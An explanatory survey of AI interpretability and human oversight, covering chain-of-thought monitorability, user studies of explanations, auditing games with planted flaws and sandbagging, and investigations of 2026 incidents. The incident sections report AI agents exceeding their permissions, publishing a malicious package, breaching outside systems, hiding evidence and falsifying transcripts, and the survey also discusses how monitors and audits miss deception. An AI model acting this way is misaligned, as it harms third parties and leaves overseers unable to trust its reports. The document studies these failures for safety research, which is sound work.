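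Unwritten reasoning improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. The base model is the network after its first, longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies want better base models for almost every purpose, so they are likely to get more unwritten reasoning even if they don't want it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish the figures for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

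Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. According to a news report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Looping gives the model more computation per token, none of which appears in the chain of thought.

A model that can reason silently may not usually do so, and OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. It still concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. Some direct evidence comes from Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, which reports that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. Astra differs from its predecessors in several ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the decline was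 due to lower perplexity.

In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. It called this good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but further training after the base stage and longer thinking both reduced the ability. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning, a common form of such further training, can increase it, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings may concern different kinds of training, but the March result is now hard to rely on as reassurance about new models.

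### What a passed test is worth

A failure in these tests is usually more conclusive than a success. If a heat map stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, it cannot be showing what the weights encode. If a model uses even one hint without mentioning it, its chain of thought is not a complete record of its reasoning. A success shows only that the method works on a case somebody already understood.

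How far this success extends to unknown problems depends on how closely they resemble the known ones. Suppose a method finds 20 out of 20 planted faults. If real faults were a random draw from the same population, its developers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 14 per cent of them. But experimenters plant faults that they can think of and know how to insert. Testing the method on another 2,000 hospital tags would show precisely how often it detects hospital tags, but would not help estimate how often it detects a hidden aim. People can also manipulate explanations, so a method that passes tests on an honestly built model may mislead an auditor who examines someone else's model.

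Cheng gives a real example of a property that nobody had thought to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its chain of thought than any of the models that have followed it, but nobody knew this when Google released it because no benchmark for the ability existed. Auditing games partly solve this problem because the people searching for a flaw do not know what it is, but somebody still has to think of the flaw and plant it.

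## Experiments on whether explanations help people oversee AI

Few researchers run experiments on whether explanations help people. Only 11 per cent of the machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed included a user study. DARPA, however, required such experiments in its first explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the intended users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items of interest in large amounts of data, often wrongly, and who has to decide which ones to report. Another is an operator who has to decide which missions to give to an autonomous vehicle. The programme aimed to help such users understand AI systems, manage them well and trust them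 "appropriately", meaning only as far as the systems deserved.

Gunning and Aha acknowledge that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but they insist that an explanation works only if it helps its user. The evaluation plan therefore had people do a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with explanations switched off, and with a conventional system that could not produce them. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance and trust. Finding and correcting the system's errors is most of what an overseer does, but the plan listed it as "extra credit".

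About 12,700 people took part, most of them unsupervised on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments. Turek, who managed the programme, summarised the results in 2021 in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

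In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer more accurately than whether the lung had collapsed. They had learned something about the algorithm, but doctors also need to know when to overrule it.

The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that measuring the effects of explanations still needed much more work. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but then let them work on a wide range of tasks, so their results are hard to compare. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) view users' trust as the programme's central aim. They argue that the field the programme shaped has put too much effort into post-hoc explanations and too little into checking whether outputs are right.

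### Accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

In most experiments on explanations, people answer questions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Some also see an explanation of the advice, and researchers compare them with those who don't. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject.

Researchers need both numbers, because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them. He can only approve or refuse, so whenever he rejects wrong advice he makes the right decision. The figures are invented:

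| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 79 | 80 |

With the explanations, the officer is slightly more accurate overall but catches three of the model's errors instead of eight. He would be more accurate still if he approved whatever the model approves, but then his review would add nothing to the model's decisions.

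*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight early studies in which explanations seemed to help people, but in all of them the AI would have done better by itself. In a nutrition task, people alone were right 46 per cent of the time, the AI alone 75 per cent, and people with the AI 74 per cent. When the AI is that much better than the people, any explanation that persuades them to follow the AI will raise their score.

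### Explanations against a simple confidence score

Bansal and his co-workers, including Dan Weld, the computer scientist who had called explanation the key problem in AI safety, designed a fairer test. They chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right. The AI was 84 per cent accurate, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

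The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88 per cent, which is not a significant difference. None of the types of explanation they tried did significantly better than the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

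The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The reason is clearest for the law questions. No software could explain those answers well, so the researchers wrote short arguments themselves, including arguments for wrong answers. Participants therefore read a competent case for a wrong answer whenever the AI recommended one.

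Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often. But an overseer who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one, and people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants liked explanations more than their results justified. On the law questions, 63 per cent of those who saw this adaptive kind of explanation rated the AI's help useful, against 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Many studies rely on such ratings. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review in which user questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust, all of which a person can rate highly while still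 accepting every wrong answer.

### Readable models and a flat with three bathrooms

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations added to a model's answers. Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can read, but this does not guarantee better oversight either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features of the flat. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose flats and weights so that the two versions of the model predicted the same price for nearly every flat, which meant that only the presentation differed.

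In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see a two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average, against $206,000 for those who could not see its weights. Seeing the two-feature model therefore helped people understand it, but it did not lead them to follow the model's good predictions more closely or to estimate prices more accurately. Participants who could see an eight-feature model guessed its predictions worse than any other group, with an average error of $261,000.

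The researchers then showed them a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People with a readable model could see that weight, which was enough information to spot the mistake. Yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people without one. A repeat of the experiment with prices scaled down to normal American levels had the same result.

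It did not happen in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimate before seeing the model's. In the fourth, a message pointing out that the flat was unusual removed the difference. Goldstein and colleagues think the visible weights gave people too much to look at, so they failed to notice how unusual the flat was. A readable model is still useful to a regulator or developer, who has time to ask why a bathroom is worth $350,000, but someone who has to judge one flat after another may do better with a warning.

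Experts can misread explanations too. Goldstein and colleagues cite work by Kaur and her co-workers in which data scientists trusted two popular tools too much and misused them. One was software for SHAP, the method that divides a model's score among its inputs. The other displayed a readable type of model, with a graph of each input's separate effect. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, which is a reason for caution about surveys where users say explanations helped them.

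### When checking becomes cheaper

Some researchers concluded from such results that people cannot help relying too much on machines. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, while accepting the AI's answer took none. For example, to check an AI's answer about a passage of text, a participant had to read both the passage and the explanation.

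A simple formula captures the idea. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, V the amount of effort a person thinks it is worth to catch an error, and c the effort of checking. She should check when

p × V > c

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and she thinks catching an error is worth a minute. Checking is then worth up to 12 seconds. If she can solve a small maze in 10 seconds, she will check the AI's answer anyway, and an explanation adds little. If a large maze takes three minutes, she will accept the answer unless she has a quicker way to check it. A highlighted route she can follow in 10 seconds is quick enough, but written directions that take a minute are not. An explanation therefore changes her behaviour only if it cuts the checking time from more than 12 seconds to less.

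Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and highlighted a route to it as an explanation. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people were. When its suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

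The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance, and people also became more accurate. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more than harder ones, such as a list of directions reading "left, up, right, up". Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance. Explanations were worth more money to participants when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

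This explains much of the disagreement between studies. A highlighted route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for the law questions made an answer more convincing without making it much easier to check. Most feature attributions have the same weakness. The explanations of why Ana was refused a loan, for example, gave the loan officer information about the model but not about whether she would repay.

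### Making people think first

If people accept advice because that is easiest, designers can make accepting it harder. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in an experiment, summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people estimated the nutritional content of food from photographs. They used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before the AI's explanation appeared. People then accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted correct advice less often, so part of the gain was lost. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

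The third experiment with flats may have worked in a similar way. A readable model did not make people worse at spotting the three-bathroom mistake when they had to name their own price before seeing the model's price. They had already looked at the flat, so the model's weights could not distract them from it.

Critch and Krueger asked which features of an explanation people prefer and which improve their judgement, and these results begin to answer that question. They suggest that designers should not expect people to prefer the features that improve their judgement. A company that chooses its oversight tools by asking staff which one they like may well choose the tool that lets staff accept answers fastest.

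### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They measured effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

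Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but explanations may still have an effect. The analysis combined explanations that people could easily check with ones they could not, and if some help while others hurt, the average can be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues expected the effect of an explanation to depend on other things, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

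Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. An AI that classified pictures of birds with 73 per cent accuracy helped people improve from 81 to 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored only 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with an AI that scored 73 per cent by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

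This is a problem for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers, the case that many safety researchers worry about most. Those overseers cannot rely on knowing the answer, so they need something like the highlighted route, which lets people who could not have solved the maze quickly see that someone else's solution is wrong.

Nearly all those experiments were done before people commonly worked with language models. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models and image generators. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. The overall pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

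This time, people improved more over what they could do alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Language models may give more useful explanations than older systems because they can write out a solution that a person can follow step by step. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

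Even if explanations caused the improvement, that would not show that people had become better overseers. Explanations also improved the loan officer's results, from 78 right decisions to 79, because he followed a good model more often. To tell whether people are checking the AI better or just following it more, researchers have to report what people did when the AI was wrong. The 2026 analysis combines overall performance scores, which do not separate out those cases.

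It is also of little use for judging oversight of AI agents, because it includes only experiments that measured how well people did the same task without AI. A study in which people watched an agent work for hours and stopped it if it misbehaved would usually lack that measurement. Vaccaro and colleagues do find that people and AI did better when they divided up the work than when they did not. In principle, this might favour giving an overseer specific things to check, but an average over writing, coding and medical tasks is not enough to support that conclusion.

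### Results that do not fit

The effort of checking does not explain all the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would already help in medium mazes, but it did not. They could argue that those mazes were still too easy for the route to save enough effort, but their theory does not specify in advance how much is enough, so it can fit almost any result of this kind.

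The experiment on flat prices is a more serious exception. People who saw the model's weights did worse than those who did not. If the weights had only failed to make the price easier to check, people should have ignored them and done as well as everyone else. Persuasion does not explain the result well either, because people who saw the weights did not follow the model's ordinary predictions more closely. Distraction is the most likely cause, and it is a separate way for an explanation to do harm. This fits Turek's finding that the effort of interpreting explanations can hinder users.

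When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw the highlighted words were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. This result does not fit the idea that explanations merely persuade. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. If so, the explanation did little harm because people could easily check the answer without it.

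Turek's finding that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong conflicts more directly with what Bansal and colleagues found for beer reviews and law questions. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because Turek's summary gives no figures and the DARPA teams worked on many different tasks. Those tasks may have included more explanations that revealed an error, as the highlighted route did. It isn't safe to assume that explanations generally help when the AI is wrong, or to assume the opposite.

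### From paid volunteers to trained auditors

Nearly all the detailed experiments used people recruited online, who had little reason to care about the outcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues typically paid $4 for 20 minutes. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review. An auditor who examines a model for a week has more time, better tools and a professional reputation to protect. The maze study found that people check more when a right answer is worth more to them, so auditors will probably rely less on unverified answers than these volunteers did.

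The evidence on whether skill helps is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. The 2026 analysis found that online workers gained less from AI than other people, which suggests that experiments on online workers may underestimate what professionals can gain. But Kaur's participants, who were data scientists using tools made for their profession, still trusted those tools too much.

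Auditors also have a harder job than the volunteers. In these experiments the AI was wrong in 16 to 35 per cent of cases, so a participant who checked carefully would soon find an error. If a monitored system misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, an auditor who spends 10 seconds checking each task will spend an average of at least 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each error found. That effort is clearly worthwhile for a company trying to prevent a disaster, but the person doing the checking may feel differently after several hundred harmless tasks. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how well people stay attentive.

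The volunteers also did not face an AI that was trying to mislead them. In the mazes, the explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake. Real explanations may not, and leaving the mistake out would help a deceptive model avoid detection. If checking reveals an error only a fraction q of the time, the value of checking falls from p × V to p × q × V. For an explanation that is quick to check but unfaithful, q can be close to zero. An overseer who checks such an explanation carefully and finds nothing may become more confident than if she had not looked.

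Auditors can protect themselves by testing an explanation instead of just reading it. A review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, found that explanations contributed most to understanding when users could interact with the system and adapt it, but that few systems allowed this. One DARPA project let people test explanations of image classifiers in which an attacker had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. An explanation tool helped people guess what the trigger looked like, and they could then add it to other pictures to see whether the classifier failed. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than the available automated systems.

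## Audits of models with hidden flaws, and use inside AI companies

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. These games are closer to what safety researchers want than experiments with volunteers and mazes, because the auditors are specialists and the flaw is not obvious. The auditors' findings can also be checked against the planted flaw, whereas an audit of a commercial model has no known answer.

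### Three teams out of four

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to win high scores by unintended means, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme.

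The result shows that people can find a concealed flaw without knowing in advance what it is. It provides much less evidence about interpretability, because a team might succeed by reading activations, searching the training data or getting the model to reveal the flaw in its output. One technique introduced with the game takes the last approach, which doesn't require looking inside the network. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information in its replies may reveal it in the user's message.

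To measure how much each route helped, Anthropic would have had to repeat the game with and without it, but people who know the answer cannot play again. Researchers at the company later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their activation verbalisers this way. Agents with a verbaliser did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the flawed model's training data. This matters for outside auditors, who can seldom search a company's data. However, the test involved only one deliberately misaligned model.

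### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many flaws. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained some copies on 3,000 example conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had displayed it.

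Many of the models revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the harsher one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each audited model 16 times per condition, for a total of 896 investigations in each condition.

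| What the investigator had | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

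The three best tools don't use activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five that do, including sparse autoencoders and the question-answering verbalisers of Karvonen and colleagues. On models trained on documents, with the milder concealment training, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the harsher concealment training, the investigator's success rate was nearly 4 percentage points lower with the interpretability tools than with conversation alone.

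Tools with access to activations look better in some individual cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with a verbaliser. But two of the tools without access to activations reached 15. This was also one of the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so the results may overstate how well all the tools work.

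Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped, probably because of how the investigator used them. The autoencoder and the verbaliser read activations from 50 general prompts, and a model is unlikely to represent Anthropic's researchers while it answers a question about something else. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Activations can show only what a model is computing at that moment, so auditors looking for a flaw with a trigger may have to find the trigger first.

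### Good evidence, badly used

An interpretability tool can produce the right clue and still not help its user, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, the people who could see every weight of a model that predicted flat prices still failed to notice an implausible number of bathrooms.

One of the models was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to the flaw. But the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the flaw.

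Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator spent its time on these false confessions. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and half of those investigations pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The investigator also left useful tools unused. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, which is why the version with a helper did so much better.

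A more capable investigator might use more of this evidence. Haiku 4.5 was already a modest model when the study appeared, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow. Their comparison therefore measures what one agent could do with a tool, and understates how much information the tool contains.

The benchmark is also a poor test of false alarms, because every model had a flaw and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. A company would not accept that error rate from an auditor.

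### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game run by the UK's AISI. Some of the models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and others did not. A company that believed a sandbagged result might release the model with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to make it look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had 160 working hours to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could read transcripts, try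 different prompts and apply probes for deception.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. It would have done better by flagging every model, which would have got two right, or none, which would have got three right.

The blue team had relied too much on transcripts and prompting. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural, while quirks in the other models looked like signs of sandbagging. The probes did better, correctly identifying one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team could not tell which of their warnings to trust.

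In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and the team identified the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the final score was still only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than establishing whether there was any. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but it doesn't tell an auditor whether the model was hiding something.

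The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when everyone knew which models had hidden flaws. The method looked promising, but there was no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. One blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, are too few to calculate error rates. But the game does show that a prepared opponent can make a probe give wrong results with little effort.

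### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

How useful these games are depends on how closely planted flaws resemble unintended ones. Planted flaws are probably easier to find. Researchers usually create them with a short burst of extra training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of what the network represents. A tool may therefore be detecting traces of the planting. A flaw that develops gradually, during months of training on millions of different tasks, may be spread more thinly across the network.

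The AuditBench results are consistent with this worry. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. These groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had planted and hidden them. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group, if any, is most like a flawed commercial model.

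Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Their red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided by itself to underperform might have to plan this in writing, where an overseer could read it. But it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out the hidden ability, which a password-locked model does not do.

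Auditors' expectations also matter, because anyone playing an auditing game knows there is probably something to find. In "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur" (January 2026), Anthropic described a test of whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. Its audit of Claude Mythos 5 later that year gave no warning of behaviour that Anthropic came to regard as seriously misaligned. Success with planted saboteurs was a poor guide to how well audits would catch a different problem, an over-eager commercial model.

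### Reading real models before release

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has made interpretability part of these tests, and has used it most often to look for information that is represented inside a model but doesn't appear in its output.

In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of a scenario being fake or suspicious, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations and repeated some of the safety tests, the model misbehaved more often. Part of its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them as tests. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because suppressing part of a network may disturb other things too, but the researchers could not have replaced this experiment by reading the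 model's answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalisers used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and helped to diagnose other safety problems. The researchers checked these findings independently, using methods such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. This was the right precaution because verbalisers are known to produce false claims, and it also means that their main contribution was to suggest what to check.

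According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and a verbaliser described the act as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare.

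The interpretability evidence here is evidence about why the model acted as it did. An attentive reader of the log could have noticed the break-in and objected to it without knowing anything about activations. But the deletion might have been either clumsy or deceitful, and a developer deciding what to fix would want to know which. How much the features prove depends on how often they are also active during honest cleanup.

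This work plays a supporting role in Anthropic's formal safety arguments. As part of its case in one risk report, Anthropic argues that its model could not have undermined the alignment assessment. The evidence it lists includes the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage, exercises with deliberately flawed models and, last, interpretability investigations that the company calls exploratory.

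### The model that said it was in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and it later published a much fuller assessment of four incidents. In each exercise, the model had to obtain a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

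In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted the model's own explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that description, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The model's explanation was plausible but probably unfaithful, and the company's investigators had accepted it even though they had full access to the model.

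They changed their minds mainly because of behavioural experiments. When they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

The investigators also returned to chosen moments, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. When they added stronger signs of a real network shortly before the model committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without these signs. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked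 for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because of what it has already done. To test an explanation of an incident, investigators should remove the supposed cause and see whether the failure stops. This experiment is close to that test, and investigators could do all of it without reading the model's activations.

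### What the activations added

Anthropic then used two interpretability tools to check whether the model had doubts that it did not write down. The first measures how closely an activation resembles those that normally come before a particular word. It detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The second was a natural language autoencoder, a type of verbaliser. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

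These numbers are suggestive but hard to use. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the verbaliser described a real Stripe checkout page having loaded. That description could reflect a hidden belief about the internet, or just mean that the page had loaded properly. The 19 per cent figure also means little unless we know how often the verbaliser produces such a description when a model has no doubts.

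The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation while the model answered questions about what it was doing. They found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They note that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply be a fair summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

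A control used another model from the incidents, an unreleased research model that often said it would not attack a real target and then carried on with its task anyway. Signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 such answers and in none of the answers where it really stopped. But on the main question, there were only 15 answers where it stopped to compare against. If signs were equally common in both groups, at 10 in 210, the chance of finding none in 15 answers would still be about 50%.

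Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and says that they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Of its four methods, it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd after an incident in which the written reasoning had misled the company, but it probably reflects how new the other methods are. The investigation found no definitive root cause in the model's training.

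Investigators of the year's other large incident seem to have had even less to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. In a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not question the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Some agents had also researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

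Henry takes this as an argument for reading activations, which an agent cannot edit the way it can edit a log file. The argument is sound but limited. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents that work for a long time in complex environments, so the investigators might have learned little even with full access.

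### Monitors that watch models at work

After the incidents, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have detected them. The live monitors it had recently built to block escapes from test environments caught them reliably. Its cyberattack classifiers, which protect models on general release, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A probe-based version given only the model's actions flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each. These simple tools succeeded on a fairly easy problem, since the model was openly hacking and the classifiers did not have to decide whether it had permission. Because they do not make that distinction, they would raise alarms constantly during security exercises, so Anthropic does not run them there.

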